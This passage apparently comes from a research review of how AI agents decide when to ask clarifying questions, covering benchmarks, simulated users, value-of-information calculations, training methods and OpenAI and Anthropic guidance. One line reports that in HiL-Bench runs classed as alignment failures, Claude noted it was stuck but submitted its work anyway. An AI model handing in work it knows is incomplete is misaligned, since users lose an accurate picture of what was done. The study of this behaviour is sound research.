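|---|---|---|---|---|
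| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol asked the most questions and did best, but its questions were not much better aimed than the others'. In 17 of the larger tasks, it asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. It would have done about as well by choosing at random which facts to ask about.

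The operator answered only questions about specific things, so an agent that asked "any other constraints?" learned nothing. Without this rule, an agent could have collected every fact with one question. But a real dispatcher would probably mention that vehicle 1 was needed back early if asked whether anything was unusual that day. The test may therefore underestimate how well agents would do with a helpful expert.

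*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle gaps in their instructions that mostly become apparent only after they start work. Human annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, one database question asks about "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. When given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved 39% and 9%. The other three models' scores fell further.

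The method guarantees a large drop in score for any agent that doesn't ask, because the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. An agent also has to find every gap in a task. Claude found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four only 14% of the time, and at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. The 36% is close to its actual score of 39%, so missed gaps could account for most of the drop.

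In 45% of the runs that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

### Simulated users

In most tests where agents can ask questions, a language model plays the user, because hiring people for thousands of runs would be too expensive. To check how realistic this is, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, the people left the fact that would have corrected it out of 43% of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated operator left it out of 7%. The researchers then adjusted the simulator to match the people, which raised its figure to 48%. The results in the table above come from this adjusted version.

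The participants weren't real dispatchers. They read the facts from notes, and the instruction to answer only specific questions may have made them less forthcoming. The difference in replies also had little effect on the final result. After up to two revisions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's plans were unworkable in 7.6% of sessions with people and 6.1% of those with the ordinary simulator. An agent that gets two more attempts can often repair a plan even when the user explains little.

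Larger comparisons have found that simulated users are too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators tended to give all their information at the start and stay polite, and they seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

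Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

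*LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025) is more favourable to simulation. In 100 examples, a person replaced one of the simulated colleagues that an agent was collecting information from. The conversations and results were broadly similar, although people wrote slightly longer replies and asked the agent more questions. These people had the relevant documents in front of them, which made vague answers less likely.

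Some designers prevent simulated users from being too helpful by telling them to answer only what the agent asks. In an example from *iPrefBench* (2026), a user wants to repay a friend who bought concert tickets for them both. When the agent asks which friend, the user gives the name but not the $85 amount, which the agent also needs. A real person might well have mentioned both. The rule ensures the agent gets credit only for what it asks, but it may make agents look less successful than they would be with a talkative user.

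Simulated users can therefore raise or lower agents' success rates. Differences between agents tested with the same simulated user are probably more reliable than the rates themselves, although a different simulated user might favour a different agent.

### Gaps the agent could not see

These tests are better evidence of what happens when an agent lacks important information than of how often agents fail in ordinary work, which they are not meant to measure. Researchers often leave out details because agents fail without them, whereas real users may leave out less, or leave out things the agent can easily work out.

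It may also seem unfair to score an agent against an intention it had no way of knowing, but whether this matters depends on what the score is for. If the user wants to know what could go wrong if she leaves out a rule, it doesn't matter whether the agent could have guessed the rule. But if the score is supposed to measure the agent's judgement, the task has to give the agent some reason to suspect that a rule is missing.

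The tests differ in how far they meet this condition. Pu and colleagues discarded tasks that still made sense after the cut but meant something different, and Tang and colleagues told agents to ask before planning. A user who asks about "quick pit stops" has also clearly left something undefined. But a question about treating bleeding is complete, and nothing in it suggests that the user was thinking of tonsil surgery. An agent that asked about every detail such a question might have contained would exhaust its user.

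AM-Bench, Ask2Decide and the deep-research study also did not give the same incomplete tasks to human workers. People would miss some of these gaps too, so the scores can't show whether agents are worse than a new colleague at noticing what an instruction leaves out.

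## Calculating and timing a clarifying question

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions must still decide whether to ask about it. A question takes up the user's time even when the answer changes nothing, but a wrong guess may waste far more of it.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Suppose an agent is about to prepare the sales report and sees a 30% chance that it has misread which report the manager wants. A wrong report will set her back 20 minutes, and answering a question will take her 3. (These numbers are invented.)

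If the agent goes ahead without asking, the manager loses 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes on average. A clear answer would prevent that loss, so the question saves 6 minutes and costs 3, and the agent should ask. In general, it should ask when

chance of misreading × loss from misreading × chance of a useful answer > cost of asking

The chance of a useful answer matters because only 57% of people's replies in Tang and colleagues' sessions contained the fact the agent needed to correct its plan. If the manager did no better, a question would save 3.4 minutes, barely more than the time it takes.

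Suppose the agent has done half the work before it considers asking. If it has misread the request, it has already lost 10 of the 20 minutes, and an answer can save only the other 10. The expected saving falls to 1.7 minutes, so the agent should carry on without asking, although the same question was worth asking at the start.

These sums change when the agent is about to do something it can't undo. Suppose the report goes to customers, and sending them the wrong one would take the manager 600 minutes to put right. A question asked just before the agent presses "send" comes too late to save any of the work, but it can still keep the wrong report from going out.

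| When the agent asks | Minutes saved on average | Worth asking if the chance of misreading is above |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, if every answer is useful | 6 | 15% |
| At the start, if 57% of answers are useful | 3.4 | 26% |
| Halfway through, if 57% are useful | 1.7 | 53% |
| Just before emailing customers, if 57% are useful | 103 | 0.9% |

An agent that is 99% sure of the request should therefore still check before it emails the customers. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly cared both whether they had permitted an agent's action and whether they could undo it.

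Sometimes the agent should look for the answer itself before asking. If it is about to open the shared drive anyway, it may find only one sales report there, which would answer its question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) examines this choice when several tasks compete for one person's attention. A search leaves her free to help with the other tasks, but it takes the agent's time, and each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If the agent asks instead, it can work on something else until she replies.

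### From decision theory to AI agents

Decision theorists developed this reasoning long before AI agents existed. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" linked the value of information to the decision it might improve.

In 1999, Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied decision theory to software that might interrupt its user. His program LookOut read each email that a person opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open her calendar and fill in an appointment. To choose, it needed a score for each option in each case, such as these invented ones:

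| | She wants an appointment | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fill in the appointment | 1 | 0 |

With these scores, LookOut should do nothing if the probability is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and 75%, and act if it is above 75%. If she is busy and a needless question scores only 0.4, asking is best only between 40% and 67%. Horvitz also found that people spent longer on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering it for those messages.

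Choosing which question to ask is a separate problem. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, give the example of someone who wants help with a computer running the Ubuntu operating system. Asking which version she has is likely to help, but asking who made her wifi card probably won't, and asking whether she has one exact version will probably just get a "no". Their program scored a question by the usefulness of each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer was.

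The researchers collected 77,097 posts from technical help forums, each with a question someone had asked about it and the reply, and trained the program on 80% of them. For 500 of the other posts, the program ranked ten possible questions, and two experts each picked the best one. The program's first choice matched at least one expert's pick 27.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for a similar neural network and 17.5% for a random choice. Its advantage over other neural networks was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the original question from the options. The experts seldom agreed on the best question, although they usually accepted each other's choice as reasonable. The program did not assess whether any question was worth asking.

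Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models make that decision as well. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question it could ask, it then imagines the possible answers and calculates

value of the question = Σ [P(answer) × *V*(after that answer)] − *V*(now)

where *V* is the expected result of the best action available. The model subtracts a fixed cost per question, asks the question with the highest remaining value, and acts once no question is worth more than it costs. This calculation averages over the possible answers, whereas Tang and colleagues' measure in the previous section looked at the worst case.

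Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping online. A correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so it was worth asking more questions to get one. A rule such as "ask until you are 90% confident" doesn't adjust for that difference. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

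However, the researchers set the value of success and the penalty for each question. An office agent would have to guess both. The penalty also depends on the question, since "March or April?" takes less effort to answer than "What would you like the report to cover?" *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) bases the penalty on the length of both the agent's message and the user's reply. Neither adds a penalty until it exceeds a word limit, and the penalty then rises until the text is twice that length.

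### When the answer arrives

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment on how the value of an answer changes during a task. The experiment used 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW, the collection described in the previous section: 36 short jobs using software tools, 30 office tasks in a simulated company, and 18 repairs to real code.

Each model tried each task three times under each of seven conditions, for 6,048 runs in all. In one condition it had the full instruction from the start, and in another it never received the missing piece. In the other five, a message from the user supplied the missing piece 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. These percentages are based on how many actions the model usually took when it had the full instruction. The message read like an afterthought, such as "By the way, please give me the result in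 CSV format."

The agents could not ask questions in these runs, so the results show how much an answer would help at each point, whether or not the agent would have thought to ask.

Gulati and colleagues predicted that the value would fall as the agent committed itself to a guess:

value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

They define *C*(*t*) as the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. Taken literally, this share could reach 100% after one action, so it makes more sense as a share of the whole task. In the office example it was half, which is why the value of the question halved. They expected *C* to rise quickly when the goal was missing, because the goal affects almost every step, and more slowly when an input was missing, such as which file to use, because an agent can often find the file by looking around.

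The formula assumes that every action carries the same possible loss and cannot be undone. An agent can often rewrite a table or a piece of code, so a late answer may be worth more than the formula implies. The formula also fails when the last step carries most of the possible loss. If an agent has done nine tenths of the work on the customers' report but has not yet sent the email, nearly all of the possible loss is still ahead.

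The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts.

| Tasks and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Software tools, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
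| Code repair, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Code repair, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Simulated company, goal | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| Simulated company, input | 19% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 29% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task, while information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway. The first conclusion fits the tool tasks well. In one, the user wanted a spreadsheet file but had not named the format, and all three models the researchers describe chose a different one. When told the format 10% of the way through, the models got it right. When told at 50%, two of the three had to throw away several steps, and by 90% all three had finished the job in the wrong format.

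The same conclusion does not hold for code repair, where learning the goal at 90% still raised success from 46% to 71%. The steep fall in the tool tasks was also measured on only 18 task-model pairs. The evidence on inputs is weaker still. In the tool tasks, agents given the missing input at 30% or 50% did only 3 percentage points better than agents never given it, out of a possible gain of 24. Input information kept more of its value in code repair, but so did information about the goal.

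According to the paper's abstract, an answer after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no answer at all. This was true in the tool tasks when a missing input was supplied 90% of the way through, where agents succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% when they got no answer. But in code repair, information that arrived 70% or 90% of the way through helped with every kind of gap in the instructions. The simulated company's tasks can't show whether late answers hurt, because agents usually failed them even with full instructions.

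The results show no clear reason for agents to wait, so checking the goal in the first few steps is still good advice. How quickly an answer loses value seems to depend at least as much on how easily the agent can redo its work as on what kind of information is missing.

The researchers also ran 300 sessions, 100 for each of three models, in which agents could ask clarifying questions. All the tasks came from the simulated company.

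| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | Not given |

The instructions warned the agents that information might be missing and told them to ask for it. Gemini still never asked, and Claude and GPT-5.2 might have asked less without the warning. Claude asked fewer questions than GPT-5.2 but succeeded more often, perhaps because it asked better questions or because it was better at the tasks.

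Gulati and colleagues say that both models asked too late about goals. But the early deadline for goals comes mainly from the tool tasks. In the simulated company's tasks, whether agents learned the goal early or late made almost no difference.

All the models in the experiment date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Newer models may ask more often or sooner. They may also redo work more quickly, which would make a late answer more useful than it was in the experiment.

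### Alternatives to asking

A question usually makes the user do something before the agent can continue. The agent can instead keep working and give her a chance to correct it.

| What the agent does | What the user has to do | When she can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| States an assumption and proceeds | Read a sentence | Early if she is watching, otherwise afterwards |
| Shows a draft | Judge unfinished work | Before the agent finishes or sends it |
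| Lists its decisions as it works | Follow a changing list | During the work |
| Shows what other choices would have produced | Compare several results | Before she uses the result |

Stating an assumption can be better than asking. Suppose the agent writes "I'm using the March report" as it starts, and the manager sees the message in time in half of cases. If she always corrects a mistake she sees, the message saves her 3 minutes on average and takes a few seconds to read. If 57% of answers are useful, a question saves 3.4 minutes on average but takes 3. The message is much less useful if it appears only at the end. Wen and colleagues point out that someone who discovers a misunderstanding after reading a long report has to work out what went wrong, reword the question and run the research again.

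A draft helps most when the agent can produce it quickly and the user can easily see what is wrong with it. Horvitz recommended that programs respond to uncertainty by "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut could not determine which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user choose.

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Kevin Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto tested showing users a list of an agent's decisions. (George Pu, who led the work on LHAW, is a different researcher.) The team first interviewed 12 people who used agents every day. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, but most found the record of its reasoning hard to follow. The team then built Sidecar, a second assistant that reads the agent's work as it happens, lists choices the agent has made that the user never specified, and suggests other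 things to try. Sidecar can't change the work itself.

Sixteen employees of a large technology company made short videos or simple web applications, once with Sidecar and once without. Six used Sidecar to catch unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised that he wanted something else and stepped in. Without Sidecar, he had not understood what the agent was doing until he saw the finished screen.

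The list took effort to follow. The median rating for mental demand was 5.0 out of 7 with Sidecar and 2.5 without it. Some entries concerned decisions that users were happy to leave to the agent. A designer who wanted a sign-up list for a shared meal did not care how the program matched dishes to guests, but would have liked to know why it had chosen a particular font. The tasks were deliberately vague and the sessions short, and five people said novelty was part of the appeal. The study compared Sidecar with an ordinary interface, so it can't show whether Sidecar works better than an agent that asks questions.

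In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested showing users alternatives after an agent had finished its work. In their example, a teacher asks an agent the price of aquarium tickets for a school trip. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and finds the correct price for residents. The teacher confirms the price on the website and tells the agent to buy the tickets. If the agent had also shown the price for visitors, the teacher might have noticed the mistaken assumption before the purchase.

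In one experiment, 48 people who knew some statistics looked at AI analyses of two questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. The answer depended on choices such as which other factors to take into account. Each person saw a single analysis for one question and either three or nine for the other. When people saw several analyses, they gave extreme results about 0.28 less weight on a scale from 0 (ignoring a result) to 1 (accepting it completely). They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the analyses and found the task harder. Seeing nine analyses had little more effect than seeing three.

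The experiment probably exaggerates how far one typical analysis would mislead people, because its single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result. But it does show why users can't be expected to find the alternatives alone. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants what they would try next, only six named a specific different choice.

Showing decisions may also change how much work people hand over. The researchers who took part in *Atlas* (2026) all said they delegated more when they could see that an agent's decisions suited their project. When an agent set out the options with its reasons, one participant followed its first recommendation 80% of the time. The recommendations may have been good, or agreeing may have been easier than thinking about the alternatives.

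### An agent that does not know it has misunderstood

All these calculations depend on the agent's own estimate of the chance that it has misread the request. If the agent puts this at 5% when it is really 30%, it will calculate that a question at the start saves about half a minute, and it won't ask. High stakes give some protection, because with 600 minutes at risk, even a 5% chance makes the question worth 17 minutes. But if the other reading has never occurred to the agent, it gives that reading no probability and so calculates no benefit from asking about it, however large the possible loss.

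Having a model review finished code may not help much in finding decisions that the specification left open. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), a model reviewed programs for ten coding tasks, three times each. It was given the specification, the tests and the finished code, and asked where the program might differ from what the user intended. It named the decision that the specification had left open in only 4 of 30 reviews. A tool like Sidecar has the same weakness, because it can list only the decisions it detects. The paper instead proposes naming the open decisions before the model writes any code, since the model must settle each one to write the program.

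An agent's behaviour may show that information is missing even when the agent hasn't noticed. When Wen and colleagues withheld information from research agents, the agents changed direction more often and used more search terms that came from neither the user's question nor anything they had found. Wen and colleagues suggest treating such terms as a sign that the question is incomplete. But an agent may also introduce a new term because it knows the subject well.

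An agent that routinely reads back the file and the recipients doesn't have to notice a problem first. But the manager has to read it each time, and users already approve nearly all of the permission requests they see. Read-backs will probably work best if agents save them for irreversible actions.

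## Training agents to ask, and the rules they are given

Read-backs and lists of decisions help a user cope with an agent that seldom asks. Developers can also try to change the agent by rewarding useful questions in training or by writing rules about when to ask.

### Why models answer at once

Developers usually put a language model through preference training, in which raters (people or other models) compare replies to the same request and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this discourages questions, because a rater sees the candidate replies but not what would happen next. If a manager asks for "the sales report", a finished report looks better than "Which month?", even if it covers the wrong month. Automatic scores also discourage questions when they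 give a point for the right answer and nothing for a question, since a guess is sometimes right.

Some direct evidence for this comes from older models. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, searched UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference data, and found questions in 18.4% of the rejected replies and 13.8% of the preferred ones. They also had GPT-3.5 write the teacher's next turn at each point in recorded English lessons. Of the turns it wrote, 0.6% contained a request for clarification, compared with 3.8% of the real teachers' turns.

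To find the cause, they trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at ten points during training. The more preference training it had, the less its requests for clarification matched the places where people had made them (a correlation of −0.78). An earlier stage of training, in which the model imitated sample conversations, had no such effect.

However, Mistral asked for clarification more often after preference training (0.9% of turns) than before (0.5%), so the training seems to have made it ask at worse times. In a second family of models, preference training reduced the combined rate of clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgements by 7% or 12%, depending on the method. The UltraFeedback figures also count every question, including polite offers of more help.

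Models may notice an ambiguity and still not ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?" when there are several films. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models caught 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. But most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so the first figure overstates how well they detect ambiguity. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1. Su and Cardie attribute the models' failure to ask to rewards, but they did not vary the training, so this remains a hypothesis.

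### Rewarding what a question achieves

If raters undervalue questions because they can't see what follows, one remedy is to simulate the rest of the conversation. STaR-GATE, which Chinmaya Andukuri and colleagues published in 2024, was an early step toward this. A model questioned simulated users with different personalities, and the researchers trained it to imitate the conversations that most raised the probability it gave to an ideal answer for that user. Because this method scores whole conversations, it can reinforce a useless question that appears alongside a good one.

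Zhang and colleagues scored each question separately. Several simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, replied to it, and the score was the share who then got the right answer. With Llama 3 as the base model, answers after these questions scored 36.5 out of 100, compared with 30.9 when a reward model built from ratings of single replies chose the questions. Deciding when to ask was harder, and a version based on Llama 2 that could either ask or answer agreed with human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for choosing at random.

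CIGAsk, from September 2026, has separate rewards for what to ask and when. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each question earns credit for how much the user's reply helps:

credit = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it)

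A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer before and after the user's reply. If the reply raises it from 20% to 80%, the credit is log 4, or about 1.39, which the researchers multiply by 0.3 to get the reward. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table gives figures for two years. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user only restates the request, so the model receives little credit. If it asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user names the year, which identifies the right figure.

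The second reward depends on whether people had labelled the request ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request and gets nothing for answering one directly. A third reward is based on the accuracy of the final answer.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions about financial tables.

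| Method | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Prompt: always ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Prompt: choose whether to ask | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Imitating sample conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Reward for the answer only | 9% | 4% | 0.68 |
| Rewards for the answer and for useful questions | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
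| Rewards for the answer and for when to ask | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
| CIGAsk, all three rewards | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

Prompting alone worked poorly. When the model could choose whether to ask, it asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. Shaikh and colleagues found a similar problem when they told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions in emotional support conversations. Follow-up questions rose from 11% of its turns to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%, but were still poorly placed. Rewarding only the answer was not enough either, even with a simulated user available to reply to questions.

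CIGAsk still asks too often. About 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous. At the rates in the table, it would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous requests and 22 clear ones out of every 100, so about six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. The second reward helps explain this. If *q* is the chance that a request is ambiguous, asking earns 0.3*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*) on average and answering earns −0.3*q*. Asking therefore earns more on average whenever *q* is above one third, regardless of the stakes. The same recipe was much more selective with another base model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones.

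The training also depends on a simulated user who answers sensibly. When Li and colleagues used a weaker model as the user, its replies matched the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases they checked. The model trained with it asked clarifying questions for 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%, presumably because asking had seldom helped.

### Comparing a question with carrying on

A question can get a useful reply and still be unnecessary, because the agent would have succeeded anyway. *CLEAT* (Jiatan Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026; a different Huang led the work on AM-Bench) measures how much a question improves the agent's score. It stops a task at some point and runs it forward several times with the same hidden user goal. In some runs the agent first asks about a particular missing detail. In the others it carries on as it likes, and may ask questions of its own.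 The value of the question is the average score of the first group minus that of the second.

As in Ask2Decide, learning a fact adds nothing to the score if it doesn't change the choice. If the only two suitable flights are with the same airline but arrive at different times, asking which airline the traveller prefers won't raise the score, but asking when she has to arrive will.

Every task can't be rerun this way when the agent is in use, so a small separate program, the controller, learns to predict a question's value from the conversation. It asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. The agent trains on the same runs, and the researchers keep updating the controller because a question can become more valuable as the agent learns to use answers well, or less valuable as it learns to manage without them.

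On IN3, a test that mixes vague and complete instructions, CLEAT chose correctly between asking and going ahead on 83.95% of all instructions. It did better than that on the vague ones, asking before answering 85.6% of the time, so it must have done worse on the complete ones, asking needlessly on more than 16% of them. Without training, the same model, Qwen3-4B, chose correctly 65.7% of the time, and the best of four prompting methods raised this to 71.6%.

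Making the right choice didn't always lead to a complete answer. CLEAT recovered 67.6% of the missing details in IN3, weighted by importance. In another test, it resolved every missing point in only 34.9% of tasks. Its gains in finished work also varied widely. It scored 63.7% on travel planning, compared with 29.3% for the best prompting method, but in telecom customer service it scored 24.9%, compared with 21.3%.

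CLEAT's comparison should discourage questions that the agent could answer by looking something up. If the agent can find the arrival deadline in the user's calendar, the runs without the question will do just as well. But Huang and colleagues do not report how often the agent still asked such questions. They also ignore the user's time unless a test specifically penalizes using it, so by their rule a question is worth asking even if it helps only very slightly. The controller can choose only from a model's list of up to six missing details, so it can't ask about any detail the model missed.

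### Questions the user can answer

Asking about the right gap doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer. To study this, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) removed some of the information from reports of software faults and ran a coding agent on 700 of the shortened versions. The agent's success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% with the full reports. They then used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind of information contributes to success across different combinations of the others.

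A question from either of the two models counted as answerable by the user if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or copy, such as an error message or a version number. A person reporting a fault usually can't answer a question like "What is the middleware execution order?" The more questions a model asked, the smaller the share that were answerable.

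The researchers used both findings to train CLARITI, a small model that writes questions before the coding agent starts work. Its reward has four equal parts, which check that the questions don't request what the report already says, are specific to this report, are answerable, and concern the kinds of information that matter most. If a set of questions fails one check, it earns nothing for the later ones, which stops the model from scoring well on answerability by asking for facts it already has.

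| Missing information | Share of total importance | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | 34.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to make the change | 18.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software version and setup | 16.3% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| How to reproduce the fault | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 10.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Outside references | 6.5% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

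The order of importance is uncertain, because the confidence intervals overlap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also say that the details people most often leave out are not the ones that matter most, but their text gives expected behaviour as the most common omission, while their table gives error information.

On 250 shortened reports, the coding agent solved 22.4% with no questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with CLARITI's. The last two results differ by only three reports, but CLARITI asked fewer questions, 3.0 per report compared with GPT-5's 5.1. When the researchers left answerability out of the reward, the success rate fell to 24.4%, only two percentage points higher than with no questions.

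Even so, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, the same share as for GPT-5. CLARITI wasted less of the user's time mainly because it asked fewer questions. It also asks before anyone has opened the code, and it checks for redundant questions only against the text of the report. It may therefore ask for a version number that the agent could have found in the project's files.

Simulated users answered all the questions in these studies. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) also tested their method on people in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They removed details from long descriptions of images and rewarded a model for the share of those details it recovered by questioning simulated users, some of whom ran out of patience. In 456 sessions, 76 people tried to get an AI to reproduce a reference image. With the trained model, they came closer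 to the image, answered fewer questions and spent less time. But these people could see the reference image, so the study does not cover users who are still deciding what they want.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also write down when their models should ask, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI instructed models to ask a live user when a request was significantly unclear, but by default not to ask when a program rather than a person would read the reply. The 2025 versions put more weight on giving an answer. If the user's intention is unclear, the model should offer a safe guess or an answer that works on several readings, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. An agent should be more cautious and try to limit irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. In September 2025, OpenAI added that an agent should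 work within a scope agreed with the user, which can include points where it must stop for approval.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when something is genuinely ambiguous. It treats waiting for a person during a long task as a serious drawback. Claude should look for ways to reduce it, such as asking a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that the user can see and reverse. The constitution says the best time to stop for confirmation is usually just before a destructive action.

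Both companies want a model to work out the likely meaning first, keep its assumptions visible and take most care over irreversible actions. They differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI's idea of an agreed scope settles some stopping points in advance, while Anthropic leaves more of them to Claude's judgement during the task.

The advice OpenAI and Anthropic give to companies that build products on their models can make an agent more or less likely to ask. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5, from August 2025, included a sample prompt telling an uncertain agent to act on the most reasonable assumption and record it for the user, rather than hand the task back. The guide also recommended that agents check with the user much more readily before a payment than before a search. Anthropic's guide for its Claude 4 models offered one prompt that makes the agent act by default and look up missing details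 with its tools, and another that makes it wait for clear instructions. So a user who has read the Model Spec or the constitution still can't be sure how a particular product will behave.

If a manager and an agent agree on what it may do without asking, she knows that it will stop before it emails customers, and she can tell if it breaks the agreement. But she has to think of the risky steps beforehand, and she most needs the agent to ask about the ones she forgets. An agent that relies on its own judgement may catch a risk she never considered, but if it misses one, she won't know it faced a choice. A record of its assumptions would help her only if she read it before the email went out.

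The training methods do not yet teach the caution about irreversible actions that both companies ask for. CIGAsk's reward for asking is the same whether a mistake would lead to a wrong trivia answer or a wrong payment. CLEAT could teach this caution, because it bases a question's value on its effect on the final score, but only if the score penalises an irreversible mistake much more heavily than one the user can easily fix.
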